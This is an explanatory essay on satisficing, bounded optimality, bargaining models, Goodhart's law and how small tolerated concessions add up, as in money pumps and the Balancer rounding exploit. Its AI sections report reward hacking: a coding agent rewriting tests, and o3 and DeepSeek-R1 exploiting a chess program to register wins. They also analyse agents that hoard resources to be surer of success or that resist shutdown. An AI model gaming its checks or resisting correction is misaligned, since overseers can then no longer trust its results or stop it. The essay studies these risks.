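A machine running l* is bounded-optimal, meaning that no other program would do better overall on the same hardware. It may still make many choices that a perfect reasoner would not. Some program must meet this standard, unlike perfect rationality, which no machine can achieve. The agent doesn't have to justify its own way of deciding, because the designer has already done that.

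The designer still has to decide how long to look for a good program, so the regress doesn't disappear entirely. But the designer has to search only once, and thousands of decisions can benefit. Finding the best program is also hard. Russell and Subramanian showed how to construct one for a simple class of machines, with an automated mail-sorting facility as their example.

Under bounded optimality, satisficing is rational if a program that stops at the first acceptable option is the best one the machine could run, which may be true in some environments. Russell and Subramanian complained that earlier researchers on satisficing sometimes calculated the best aspiration level but never considered whether an agent with a different design would do better.

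Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, applied the idea to human minds. They score a rule of thumb h by

E[u(result of using h)] − E[cost of using h]

The cost includes the time and attention a person could have spent on something else. The resource-rational rule is the highest-scoring one that a human brain can carry out. Lieder and Griffiths cite a 2011 result by Andrew Caplin and colleagues, who showed that satisficing with an adjustable aspiration level is the best strategy for some problems where information is costly.

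Stigler's shoppers also weighed costs against benefits, but they had to do it themselves. Lieder and Griffiths think that simple rules mostly have this trade-off built in already, through evolution, childhood development and experience, so a person can use one without knowing why it works. Those processes can fit a rule only to past conditions, so people may keep using it after conditions change. For example, someone who learned to stop after visiting three shops may still stop after three when a website will compare three hundred.

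Lieder and Griffiths write that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. Some of the evidence they review suggests that people fall short. In experiments where deciding quickly earned more points, such as judging whether more dots were moving left or right, people gathered more information than the optimal rule called for and so settled too late.

The method also makes it easy to call behaviour rational after the fact. When a model fails to predict what people do, the next step is to revise its assumptions about the resources thinking requires. That is reasonable if researchers can measure those requirements separately. If they can't, almost any habit will look like the best use of limited resources under some set of assumptions.

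### Turning down a free improvement

So far, the case for settling has been that it works out best once everything is counted. In the 1980s, the American philosopher Michael Slote went further and argued that a person can reasonably choose less than the best because it is enough. In one of his examples, someone turns down an afternoon snack she would enjoy because she is fine without it. In another, a homeowner accepts a good price for her house without trying for the highest.

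Philip Pettit objected in 1984 that a person who admits one option is better has a reason to choose it, and has nothing to say in favour of choosing the other. Ben Bradley made a similar objection in 2006 to moral theories that require people only to do enough good. Suppose such a theory requires only that 100 people survive a disaster, and 120 will survive if a bystander does nothing. A bystander who interfered so that only 100 survived would still have met the standard, even if the interference served no purpose. Some defenders now excuse people from doing the best only when it would take too much effort. This rules out the bystander's interference, but these defenders can no longer claim that anyone may refuse an improvement that takes no effort.

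In *How to Think About Satisficing* (2017), Tucker argued that the two sides were often talking about different things. He restricted the question to cases in which a person knows all her options and how they rank, so that neither ignorance nor the time and effort of searching can explain her choice. He then compared two people who choose less than the best, and counted only the second as a satisficer. The first, Mary, wants as much of some good as she can get, but gives up part of it for the sake of something else that matters to her. The second, Suzy, only wants a certain amount of the good and takes an option that provides it.

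Most defences of settling defend choices like Mary's. She might put her own family ahead of a greater benefit to strangers, or refuse to violate someone's rights. She might have to choose between two goods that she cannot measure on one scale. Or a genie might offer her any level of well-being she names, so that no level is the best and she has to pick one. These cases explain why someone would stop short of the most she could get, but they don't give her a reason to want only enough. Tucker reads even Slote's examples this way, because Slote thought that having no need of something is a reason against taking it.

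Someone who settles because settling usually gives better results is not a satisficer in Tucker's sense either, because she is still indirectly pursuing the best. Tucker's definition therefore excludes the seller who stops at 0.8 and everyone whose habits are resource-rational.

Suzy still faces Pettit's objection. Suppose she can have 9,000,001 units of well-being and chooses 9,000,000, although taking the extra unit would require no sacrifice. Tucker accepts that she has a reason to take the extra unit, but denies that she must act on it. Some reasons make a choice wrong unless something outweighs them. For example, the pain of an operation makes it wrong to operate unless a benefit such as saving the patient's life outweighs the pain. Other reasons may make a choice acceptable without making it wrong to choose otherwise. Tucker suggests that the advantage of a better option is a reason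 of the first kind while the alternative is not good enough, and of the second kind once it is.

Bradley objects that nothing supports the lesser choice. Tucker replies that nine million units of well-being are an excellent reason to choose an option, and that choosing it means rejecting the others. The same reason would support choosing an option with 9,000,001 units. He compares this to choosing which of two people to help when each would receive the same benefit. The benefit justifies helping either one, so it also justifies not helping the other.

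Other critics say that the satisficer defeats her own purposes. Tucker agrees that this is true of someone who wants as much as possible but takes less for no reason. But if Suzy's aim was to have at least nine million, she has achieved it.

Tucker concluded that the dispute is a stalemate. His replies show that the critics assumed, with little argument, that a person must always choose a better option unless something else outweighs it. But he acknowledged that he had not argued that this requirement stops once an option is good enough.

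The answer rarely matters for everyday leniency, because Pettit could accept saving a shopkeeper's time and keeping her customer's goodwill as reasons to let five cents go. The philosophers disagree only about cases such as one where a customer holds out $99.95 in one hand and $100 in the other and tells the shopkeeper to take whichever she likes. Tucker thinks she may take either, though he does not claim that she should prefer the smaller sum or must treat the two as equal.

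### People who look for the best

Psychologists call someone a "maximiser" if they try to find the best option and consider many alternatives along the way. A maximiser in this sense differs from a strict optimiser. The seller with r = 0.8 optimises and stops after five looks on average, but a maximiser might keep going well after another look has stopped being worth its cost.

Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006), in *Doing Better But Feeling Worse*, followed students looking for their first jobs. In the autumn of their final year, they filled in a questionnaire measuring how strongly they tended to maximise. High scorers found jobs with starting salaries 20% higher than low scorers did, but were less satisfied with the jobs they got and felt worse throughout the search.

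The maximisers relied more on outside sources of information and thought more about their options, including ones they had not pursued. A statistical analysis linked these habits to their lower satisfaction. According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, they were more likely to fantasise about jobs they hadn't applied for and to wish they had applied for more.

The results are correlations, because the researchers did not assign some students to search for the best job and others to stop at a good one. Students who want the best may also be more ambitious, which could raise their pay however they searched. People who score high on such questionnaires also tend to be more prone to regret and depression, and might have been less happy in any job. The study therefore doesn't show whether lowering her standards would make a student happier, or how much salary it would cost her.

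Even if maximising did cause both results, it would not follow that the maximisers had chosen badly. They did better if only pay counts, but if satisfaction counts too, the answer depends on how much pay a person would give up for it. A strict optimiser who knew she was prone to regret would treat that regret as a drawback of searching further and stop sooner. An agent that felt no regret would not have that reason to stop.

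Later work has found the link between maximising and lower well-being in many other groups. *The wellbeing implications of maximizing* (Belli, Carrillat and colleagues, 2022) combined 683 results from 108 papers, with 47,245 respondents, to find out what makes the link stronger or weaker. The large number of correlations makes chance a less likely explanation, but does not establish whether maximising lowers well-being or lower well-being leads people to maximise.

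Most research on maximising relies on self-reports. *Maximizers Abandon More Before Decisions, Regret More After Decisions* (2025) instead measured maximising from the 2022 shopping records of customers on Taobao, the largest online marketplace in China. The maximisers abandoned more purchases before deciding and had more regrets afterwards. A shopper who compares many products and buys none has wasted the time she spent searching, unless she has learned that none was worth buying.

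In surveys of a large national sample, *Choosing to be happy?* found that older adults were less likely than younger ones to describe themselves as maximisers. This lower tendency to maximise was associated with better well-being two years later, even after accounting for demographic differences and negative life events. Older people may have learned from experience that looking for the best is rarely worth it. People who are already content may also find it easier to settle.

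## What does a strict optimiser do about a small shortfall?

A strict optimiser accepts a small shortfall when it would lose more, on average, by refusing than the missing amount is worth. Otherwise it keeps trying to get the rest. It is therefore more willing than a person to accept a shortfall in some situations and far less willing in others.

### A final offer

A strictly optimising seller with an outside option of $70 accepts the $99.95 from the buyer in the shop if he would otherwise leave. She would also accept $70.01, because that is still a cent more than her outside option. Rasmusen (2020) notes in *Back to Bargaining Basics* that economists often build this into their models by having one side make a take-it-or-leave-it offer that the other accepts. People often refuse low offers they find unfair, so here the optimiser accepts more readily than a person might.

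Suppose instead that if she insists on the full price, he finds the five cents with probability q and otherwise leaves. Insisting is better than accepting only if

100q + 70(1 − q) > 99.95, or q > 0.9983

She would have to be more than 99.8% sure that he would pay the other five cents. If another buyer were ready to pay $99, she would need to be only 95% sure, because she would have less to lose. And if his offer of $99.95 will stand whatever she says, and asking takes no effort, she should ask for the five cents however unlikely he is to have them. Her tolerance is zero in all three cases, but she looks generous or petty depending on how much she risks by asking for the full price.

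### Bargaining when delay is costly

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out what two strict optimisers do when either can refuse an offer and make a counteroffer. One player proposes how to divide a sum, here $100, and the other accepts or refuses. After a refusal they swap roles, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each player has a discount factor δ, so a dollar received one round later is worth only δ dollars now. Each player knows the other's discount factor.

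Suppose both have the same δ, and let x be the share that a proposer gets when both play as well as they can. A responder who refuses will be the proposer in the next round and get x then, which is worth δx now. She therefore accepts δx or more, and the proposer has no reason to offer more than δx. He keeps the rest:

x = 1 − δx, so x = 1/(1 + δ)

The responder gets δ/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, the proposer keeps $52.63 and the responder gets $47.37. If she refused, she would get $52.63 a round later, which is worth 0.9 × $52.63 = $47.37 now. Her threshold is about $47.368, so she accepts $47.37 and refuses $47.36, even though accepting it would cost her less than a cent.

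The responder might try to do better by insisting on half. If each player plans to refuse anything below $50 and expects the other to do the same, neither gains by changing plans alone. Game theorists call such a pair of plans a Nash equilibrium, and any other division could be stable in the same way. But Ray (2006) explains in his lecture notes *Binding Agreements I* why a strict optimiser would not carry out the threat. If she is offered $49.95, she can refuse and get $50 in the next round, but that is worth only $45 now, so she is better off accepting.

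Rubinstein therefore required each player's plan to be the best one at every point the bargaining could reach, including points it never reaches. Only one division passes this test. Let M be the largest share a proposer could get under such plans and m the smallest. The responder can expect at most M from the next round, so m ≥ 1 − δM. She can also expect at least m, so M ≤ 1 − δm. Substituting each inequality into the other gives m ≥ 1/(1 + δ) and M ≤ 1/(1 + δ). Since m cannot exceed M, both equal 1/(1 + δ).

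The less the players lose by waiting, the closer the responder's threshold comes to half. If each player loses 1% per round of delay, her threshold is $49.75 and she accepts $49.95. If each loses 0.1%, her threshold is about $49.97 and she refuses the same offer. A program that can exchange offers in milliseconds may therefore have less reason than a person to accept a five-cent shortfall.

The players can differ in patience. If δ₁ is the proposer's discount factor and δ₂ the responder's, the proposer gets a share of (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). With δ₁ = 0.99 and δ₂ = 0.9, the proposer gets $91.74 of $100, and the less patient responder accepts $8.26. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* found that people playing a version with unequal discount factors were biased towards refusing inequitable offers.

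Rubinstein also considered players who each pay a fixed amount for every round. If a round costs the proposer $1.00 and the responder $1.01, the proposer gets the whole $100. If they swap costs, the proposer gets only $1.00. The one-cent difference decides who gets almost all the money, because each player knows which of them could hold out longer.

In Rubinstein's model, a proposer can ask for more at no risk until he reaches the exact point where the responder refuses. Rasmusen thinks toughness is usually riskier than that, and in his model every increase in toughness makes the talks more likely to fail. In his first example, two players choose toughness x₁ and x₂. The talks fail with probability (x₁ + x₂)/12, and otherwise the players share the money in proportion to their toughness. Two strict optimisers each choose a toughness of 3, so they split the money equally half the time and get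 nothing the other half. With $100 at stake, each gets $25 on average. Each would average nearly $50 if both chose the same very low toughness.

### A goal with a hard edge

Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if it delivers 100 units and 0 if it delivers fewer. Ninety-nine units are then worth no more to it than none. If it has 99, it will trade them for a 1% chance of 100 and a 99% chance of nothing, because an expected utility of 0.01 is better than 0. An owner who could have sold the 99 units separately would lose 98 of them on average.

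Sometimes a small shortfall really does matter. A traveller has $99 and needs $100 for the last ticket home, and the clerk won't accept less. The casino next door has a roulette wheel where a bet on red wins with probability 18/37. She bets $1 on red and doubles the bet after each loss. She can afford six bets, of $1, $2, $4, $8, $16 and $32, and a win on any of them brings her to exactly $100. All six lose with probability (19/37)⁶, or about 1.8%, so she has at least a 98% chance of getting home. The plan loses 17 cents on average, so someone who only wanted money would stay out of the casino, but it is sensible for her because $99 won't buy a ticket.

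The same behaviour is harmful if the edge exists only in how the agent is scored. A coding agent that gets a reward only when all 100 tests pass gains nothing by passing 99. If it can't fix the last fault, rewriting the test may be the only way left to get the reward. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites an experiment in which the language models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were told to win against a chess engine. A close, honest loss would have met that instruction no better than a quick one. Once the models inferred that the engine was too strong to beat by legal play, they often exploited flaws in the chess program to register a win.

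### Making sure

An agent that has delivered its 100 units may still have miscounted. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) illustrates a possible consequence with a scene from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Suppose the broom's score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. The broom gets no extra points for extra buckets, but a strict optimiser maximises its expected score, which here is the probability that the cauldron is full. If the broom is 99.9% sure and has resources to spare, it will use them to become surer. The cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim, so the broom keeps fetching water.

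How long it continues depends on what continuing costs. Suppose each further round of work removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt.

| Probability of success before | Probability after | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.99% | 0.0009 |
| 99.99% | 99.999% | 0.00009 |
| 99.999% | 99.9999% | 0.000009 |

If each round of work lowers the broom's utility by 0.001, it stops at 99.9%. If each round lowers it by 0.0001, the broom does one more round and stops at 99.99%. If the work doesn't lower its utility, the broom never stops, just as a seller who could look at offers for free would reject any offer below the maximum.

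The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same argument in 2014 about an agent whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. The agent doesn't make more than a million, because one too many would count as failure. But it can never be completely certain that it has succeeded. It may have miscounted, some of the clips may be defective, and its memory of making them may be false. So it counts them again, inspects each one repeatedly, and builds more and more computers to look for mistakes in its own reasoning. Recounting helps because the agent can replace any clip it finds missing. Soares adds that an agent still trying to raise its expected score has a reason to resist being switched off.

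In *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book, one reader argued that nobody would pay the electricity bill for an agent that never stopped optimising. The bill would restrain the agent only if its goal took account of the money or if its owner could still cut off the power. The group's organiser also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks that people who fear AI project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. But Bostrom's agent takes resources because they make success slightly more likely, not because it wants to dominate anyone.

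The group's notes also suggest that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil would make building infrastructure less worthwhile. If the paperclips are due at midnight, computers that take a year to build can't help. Extra checking can also do harm, since handling the clips might bend one and seizing a factory might provoke people to intervene. Once the chance of doing harm exceeds the remaining doubt, a strict optimiser leaves the paperclips alone. Bostrom's argument therefore works best for an agent with one goal, no deadline, and so much power that further effort is safe and uses nothing it needs.

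### Small errors in the goal

People rarely give an agent exactly the goal they have in mind. They give it a proxy, a measurable stand-in for that goal, such as a customer rating in place of good service. If the proxy is nearly right for every possible plan, a strict optimiser does little harm by pursuing it.

Let U(π) be the true value of a plan π and Û(π) its value according to the proxy. Suppose the two differ by at most ε for every plan. Let π* be the plan that is truly best and π̂ the plan that the proxy ranks highest. The loss from following the proxy is

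U(π*) − U(π̂) = [U(π*) − Û(π*)] + [Û(π*) − Û(π̂)] + [Û(π̂) − U(π̂)]

The first and last brackets are each at most ε, because the proxy is never off by more than ε. The middle bracket is at most zero, because π̂ has the highest proxy score. The loss is therefore at most 2ε.

The loss can come close to that limit. Suppose ε is 1 and two plans are truly worth 80 and 78.1. A proxy that underrates the better plan by 1 and overrates the worse one by 1 scores them at 79 and 79.1, so the optimiser picks the worse plan and loses 1.9.

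*Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the same three-part split for agents that estimate the value of a plan from recorded data. It also allows the optimiser to stop short of the top proxy score by some amount g. The middle bracket is then at most g and the total loss is at most 2ε + g, so stopping slightly early adds only slightly to the worst case.

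Errors matter more when an agent chooses one step at a time by estimating how good each resulting situation would be. In *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026), a lemma limits the loss to 2γε/(1 − γ), where γ is the agent's discount factor and ε is the largest error in its estimates. That is 18ε when γ is 0.9 and 198ε when γ is 0.99. A more patient agent, one with a higher γ, can lose more because it may repeat a slightly wrong choice at every step and the losses add up.

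### Goodhart's law

The 2ε limit holds only if the proxy is close to the truth for every plan, including plans that nobody has thought of. Testing usually shows only that the proxy is close for the plans people have tried.

Suppose there are a million plans, each worth between 0 and 100, and the proxy is within 1 point of the true value for all but one. That plan is worth nothing, but the proxy scores it at 500. The error adds only 0.0005 to the proxy's average error, and someone picking plans at random would almost never choose that plan, but a strict optimiser that considers all million plans picks it every time. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent that earned rewards at checkpoints learned to circle endlessly collecting them instead of finishing the race.

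Economists and AI researchers know this problem as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Its usual wording is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists four variants that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished, and restaurant ratings can illustrate all of them:

- **Regressional:** the restaurant with the highest rating probably had some luck with its reviewers, so it is likely to be a little worse than its rating suggests.
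- **Extremal:** higher ratings go with better food among ordinary restaurants, but a perfect average may belong to a place with only three reviews.
- **Causal:** new decor may raise a restaurant's rating without improving its food.
- **Adversarial:** owners who know that diners rely on ratings may buy fake reviews.

Large language models are prone to the extremal kind. Developers often train them to score well with an evaluator, frequently another model trained on examples of good and bad answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that high scores go with real quality early in training. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards unusual answers that the evaluator has rarely seen, and their scores depend mainly on superficial features.

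A plan's proxy score is its true value plus an error, and whether further optimisation helps or harms depends on how those errors are distributed. If true value and error are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread, true value rises on average by half as much as the proxy score, however high the score goes. In that case the optimiser still gains by going further.

The result is different if the errors have a heavier tail than the true values, meaning that extreme errors are more common than extreme successes. The highest scores then come mostly from errors. According to Maier and colleagues, recent mathematical work suggests that more optimisation becomes useless as the tail of the errors grows heavier. In the worst cases it becomes harmful, because the plans with the highest proxy scores are worse than those with lower ones. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can find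 the turning point in advance, since that would require a mathematical description of what people really want. They conclude that developers should limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI systems, for which they think the harmful case is a plausible default. However, mathematicians have proved these results only for particular families of distributions.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) studied an agent that knows its environment well enough to find the plan with the highest proxy score, where the score depends only on outcomes and not on how the agent brings them about. They proved that, under certain conditions, such an agent causes a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. They assumed that almost all possible outcomes are worth very little compared with the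 world as it is, so an agent that optimises hard for the wrong thing is likely to produce a bad one.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot. If it acts at random, it falls over, which is useless but safe. If it is superintelligent and pursues an arbitrary goal, it may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They proved that limiting the agent's capabilities to the right level between these extremes both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable results. So a less thorough optimiser can give people more of what they want. Later designs are meant to exploit this by having the agent choose at random among good options or aim for a range.

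### Where working optimisers stop

Practical programs rarely optimise fully. Soares calls the broom's procedure "sorta-argmax", because an agent with limited time can't examine every action and has to settle for the highest-scoring one it can find. Maier and colleagues note that developers often stop training a model before it reaches the optimum, sometimes on purpose.

Many commercial solvers have an explicit tolerance. Companies use them for problems such as scheduling staff or routing lorries, where some quantities must be whole numbers. While it searches, a solver keeps the best solution it has found and a bound that no solution can beat. Gurobi, a widely used solver, stops by default when the gap between the two is less than 0.01% of the solution's value. If the cheapest delivery plan it has found costs $10,000 and it has proved that no plan can cost less than $9,999.50, the gap is 0.005%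 and it stops. This is the rule of accepting anything within ε of the best, and the bound lets the solver apply it without knowing the best value.

IBM's CPLEX has the same default. SCIP, a solver from a research institute in Berlin, has a default gap of zero but still treats two numbers as equal if they differ by less than a billionth.

A shortfall of five cents on $100 is 0.05%, five times Gurobi's default optimality gap of 0.01%. That gap only determines when the solver stops searching, so a solver that has already found solutions worth $99.95 and $100 returns the one worth $100. Such a small gap also doesn't protect against a bad proxy, because a plan that scores within 0.01% of the maximum can be just as extreme as the highest-scoring plan.

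Researchers in automated planning, which looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting point to a goal, treat optimising and satisficing as separate problems. The International Planning Competition has had a track for each since 2008. Optimal planners must find the lowest-cost plan. Satisficing planners may return any plan that reaches the goal, but lower-cost plans earn more points. A plan's score is the cost of the best known plan divided by its own cost, so a plan with a cost of 20 scores 0.8 if the best known plan has a cost of 16. LAMA, which won the satisficing track in 2008, first finds a plan quickly and then uses the remaining time to look for lower-cost ones.

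Some planners let the user set how far a plan's cost may exceed the minimum. The search method A* ranks each partial plan by its cost so far plus an estimate of the cost still to come. Weighted A* multiplies that estimate by a number w greater than 1 and usually finds a complete plan sooner. If the original estimate is never too high, the plan's cost is at most w times the minimum. With w = 1.5, the user accepts a plan that costs up to 50% more than necessary.

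This tolerance applies only to the cost of a plan. In the standard version of the problem, a plan must meet the goal in full. If the goal is to deliver 100 parcels, even a satisficing planner rejects a plan that delivers 99.

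## Can a tolerant party be exploited a little at a time?

A tolerant party can lose a great deal through small concessions if it judges each one separately. Keeping a running total prevents most of this loss. When two parties deal with each other repeatedly, tolerance can also leave both better off than strict optimisation would.

### Sugar in the coffee

Theories of choice usually assume that someone who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, is also indifferent between A and C. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped this assumption because people can't tell very similar options apart.

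Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, quotes Luce's example of a man who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Someone prepares 401 cups, the first with one cube and each of the others with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so that the last has five. The man can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so he is indifferent between them, but he still prefers the first cup to the last.

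Luce called this kind of ranking a semiorder. The man prefers x to y only when

u(x) > u(y) + ε

where ε is his tolerance. After n swaps, each within his tolerance, he can be worse off by as much as nε.

Suppose the coffee drinker overlooks any difference of up to a tenth of a sugar cube, which is ten cups along the row. A trader offers him a cent to swap his first cup for the one ten places along. The coffee tastes the same to him and he is a cent richer, so he agrees. After 40 swaps he has 40 cents and a cup with five cubes in it. If he would pay a dollar to have his original coffee back, the trader can sell it to him, come out 60 cents ahead and start again.

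The man goes wrong because he compares each cup only with the one in his hand. If he saw the whole row and accepted anything within ε of his favourite, he would never take the fifth cube.

Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes a job candidate who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A. A dean lets her swap contracts for $20 each time until she has her original contract back and is $60 poorer. The coffee drinker's preferences don't form a cycle like hers, but the trader creates one by adding a cent to each swap. The blog post *Money pumping* describes the same trick with a tiny trinket that the trader later takes back.

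One objection is that the victim would notice. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* argues that the standard pump works only on someone who treats every choice as his last. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), more elaborate pumps exploit even agents who correctly foresee the offers, if their preferences are circular and they act on those preferences each time.

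### The self-torturer

The trader cheats the coffee drinker, but *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes an imaginary person who ends up in a terrible situation without being cheated by anyone.

A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has settings from 0 to 1,000, and the current rises so little from one to the next that he can't feel the difference. Once a week he may try out different settings, after which he must either stay where he was or move up by one. He gets $10,000 each time he moves up, but he can never move back down. Moving up always looks sensible, because he will feel no worse and have more money. If he moves up every week, he finishes with $10 million but is in so much pain that he would return all of it to have the device switched off.

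A defender of standard decision theory can reply that at least one of those steps must have been a mistake. If the pain at setting 1,000 is worse than losing $10 million, the average step did him more harm than losing $10,000 would, so at least one step did more harm than its payment made up for. A strict optimiser that assigned a value to every setting would stop at the setting with the highest value. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, thinks this reply amounts to denying the puzzle instead of solving it. If the self-torturer were offered just one step, between any two neighbouring settings, it would be reasonable to take the money.

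Quinn answered that the self-torturer should choose a sensible stopping point at the start and keep to it unless he learns something new. Michael Bratman added that the self-torturer should expect to regret abandoning the plan, since the reasoning that leads him to take one extra step will lead him to take the next. White objects that this explains too little, because someone who never made a plan and simply assumed he would stop in time has clearly gone wrong if he goes all the way to 1,000, even though he has broken no plan.

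Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman argued in 2012 that no single step in a series has to be irrational, even when the whole series is. They compare such a series to surfing the web when there is a memo to write. One more second never makes the difference between finishing and not finishing, but enough seconds do. A person with a goal like this is allowed to pass up what would be best at a given moment, and has to do so often enough to reach the goal, though there may be no particular second at which they must stop surfing.

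White proposes judging each step by the plans it would have been reasonable to make at the outset, whether or not the person made one. Chrisoula Andreou (2023) suggests that some outcomes can be acceptable and others unacceptable even when the person's preferences are circular. That gives the self-torturer something like a satisficer's aspiration level. He can tell that setting 1,000 is unacceptable, even though he may not be able to say which setting is best.

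### A cent, a million times

A shopkeeper who accepts $99.95 for a $100 item has given up $100 after 2,000 sales. A customer is unlikely to exploit her deliberately, because he would have to make 2,000 separate purchases and argue about five cents each time. But a program can repeat a request at almost no cost, and one cent conceded a million times is $10,000. A tolerance that is harmless between people may therefore be expensive when programs deal with each other.

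On 3 November 2025, attackers exploited a weakness of this kind in Balancer, a set of programs for trading digital currencies. The software rounded some amounts in the wrong direction. A comment in the code had described the impact of this rounding as "expected to be minimal", but the attackers built up the tiny error through many repeated trades. They took more than $100 million from Balancer across nine blockchain networks, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem*. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the security company OpenZeppelin, put the total above $120 million, including losses at other systems built from the same code.

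In October 2021, Trail of Bits, a security company that reviewed parts of Balancer's code, reported the same weakness in a related part of the system. Its reviewers couldn't determine whether anyone could exploit it there, so they listed its severity as undetermined. An error of the smallest possible unit looks trivial in a single trade, but how much it can cost depends on how often someone can repeat it and under what conditions.

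### Keeping a total

The simplest defence is to limit the sum of the concessions as well as the size of each. If cₜ is the concession at step t, the agent accepts it only when

cₜ ≤ ε and c₁ + c₂ + … + cₜ ≤ B

where B is the most it is willing to give away altogether. A seller with a tolerance of five cents and a limit of $1 per customer lets the odd cents go twenty times and then asks for the full price.

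The coffee drinker could do the same by comparing every new cup with his first one. He would accept the first swap, which adds a tenth of a cube, and refuse the second, which would bring the difference to two tenths. His loss could then never exceed ε, no matter how many offers the trader made.

An opponent may evade a limit per customer by posing as many customers, so the seller needs an overall limit too. She also has to decide what counts as a concession. Accepting $99.95 from a buyer who would otherwise have left costs her nothing, and if she counts those five cents, she may later refuse a sale she should have made. A program that doesn't remember earlier conversations has to store its running total of concessions outside them.

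Trail of Bits recommends similar protection for financial software. Automatic monitoring can raise an alarm about unusual activity, and a rate limit restricts how much can leave the system in a given period. Both can reduce the damage even when nobody has found the underlying error.

Rounding needs its own rule because it favours neither side only when nobody chooses the amounts. If a shop rounds cash totals to the nearest five cents, a customer who buys fifty $1.02 items one at a time pays $50 instead of $51. Financial programs commonly guard against this by rounding in their own favour. Trail of Bits warns that this doesn't catch every problem when a user combines several operations. Between two equal parties, it would also move the loss to the other side.

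A rule that is fair on average, whatever amounts people choose, is to round at random. A bill of $8.63 becomes $8.65 with probability 0.6 and $8.60 with probability 0.4:

0.6 × 8.65 + 0.4 × 8.60 = 8.63

Neither side can gain by splitting up purchases or picking convenient prices. The draw has to be final, though, because a customer who could cancel and try again whenever the bill went up would always pay $8.60.

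### Refusing some of the time

An agent that limits small concessions still has to decide what to do when the other side openly demands more than its share. Accepting gives others a reason to make the same demand, but an agent that always refuses loses every deal with people who honestly disagree about what is fair.

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an agent may accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have done under a fair one. Suppose a fair deal gives each side 12 and no deal gives each 8. The agent should refuse a deal that gives it 9 and the other side 14. It can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other side, because the other side gains nothing by pushing for 11 when a fair deal would have given it 12.

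The 2013 post gives no probabilities. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) explains that Yudkowsky added them later. In the ultimatum game, the responder can only accept or refuse an offer, so to lower the proposer's average share, she has to refuse some of the time.

Suppose there is $10 to divide and she thinks $5 each is fair. If he offers her s, he keeps 10 − s, and she should accept with a probability p that satisfies

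p × (10 − s) < 5, or p < 5 / (10 − s)

For an offer of $4, the limit is 5/6, or about 83.3%. If she accepts 82% of the time, he averages 0.82 × $6 = $4.92, less than the $5 a fair offer would have earned him. She averages $3.28, whereas she would get nothing if she always refused. With the probabilities in the table, his average falls further as his offer gets worse.

| Offer to the responder | Limit on p | Probability she uses | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
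|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 83.3% | 82% | $4.92 | $3.28 |
| $3 | 71.4% | 69% | $4.83 | $2.07 |
| $2 | 62.5% | 59% | $4.72 | $1.18 |
| $1 | 55.6% | 51% | $4.59 | $0.51 |

People refuse low offers more often than this. *Ultimatum Game*, a reference article that sets out Yudkowsky's rule, suggests that they may have a good reason, because a proposer often doesn't know how lenient a responder is. Suppose most responders accept $3 with probability 0.7, which earns the proposer an average of $4.90, but some lenient ones accept it with probability 0.9, which earns him $6.30. If more than one responder in fourteen is lenient, he earns more on average by offering everyone $3 than by offering $5. The others then have to refuse more often to make up for the lenient ones.

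*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how its author, who ran a risk analysis team, tried the idea on his boss before his yearly review. He said he would certainly stay if he got the top rating, and would stay with probability 90% after an average rating, 70% after a below-average one and 50% if he was put on an improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. One reader warned that in most workplaces he would lose his colleagues' trust by doing this.

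Another reader pointed out that a flat refusal of anything below half deters a calculating proposer just as well, which is true if he knows the rule and agrees about what is fair. Refusing at random works better when a low offer comes anyway, through a mistake or an honest disagreement, because most of those deals then survive. But at an 82% acceptance rate, nearly one deal in five is lost, and the two players share an average of $8.20 instead of $10.

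Repeated offers are a more serious problem. If the proposer may try again after a refusal, he can offer $4 first and $5 only if she turns it down. He then averages

0.82 × 6 + 0.18 × 5 = 5.82

which is better than being fair from the start. If he can repeat the $4 offer as often as he likes, she is almost certain to accept eventually. Samin's suggested remedy is to turn down all the early offers, bargain until the other side won't go any further, and only then decide at random. This can go wrong when someone returns with a better offer for a good reason, such as having learned that the item is worth more, because the responder may be unable to tell new information from a tactic.

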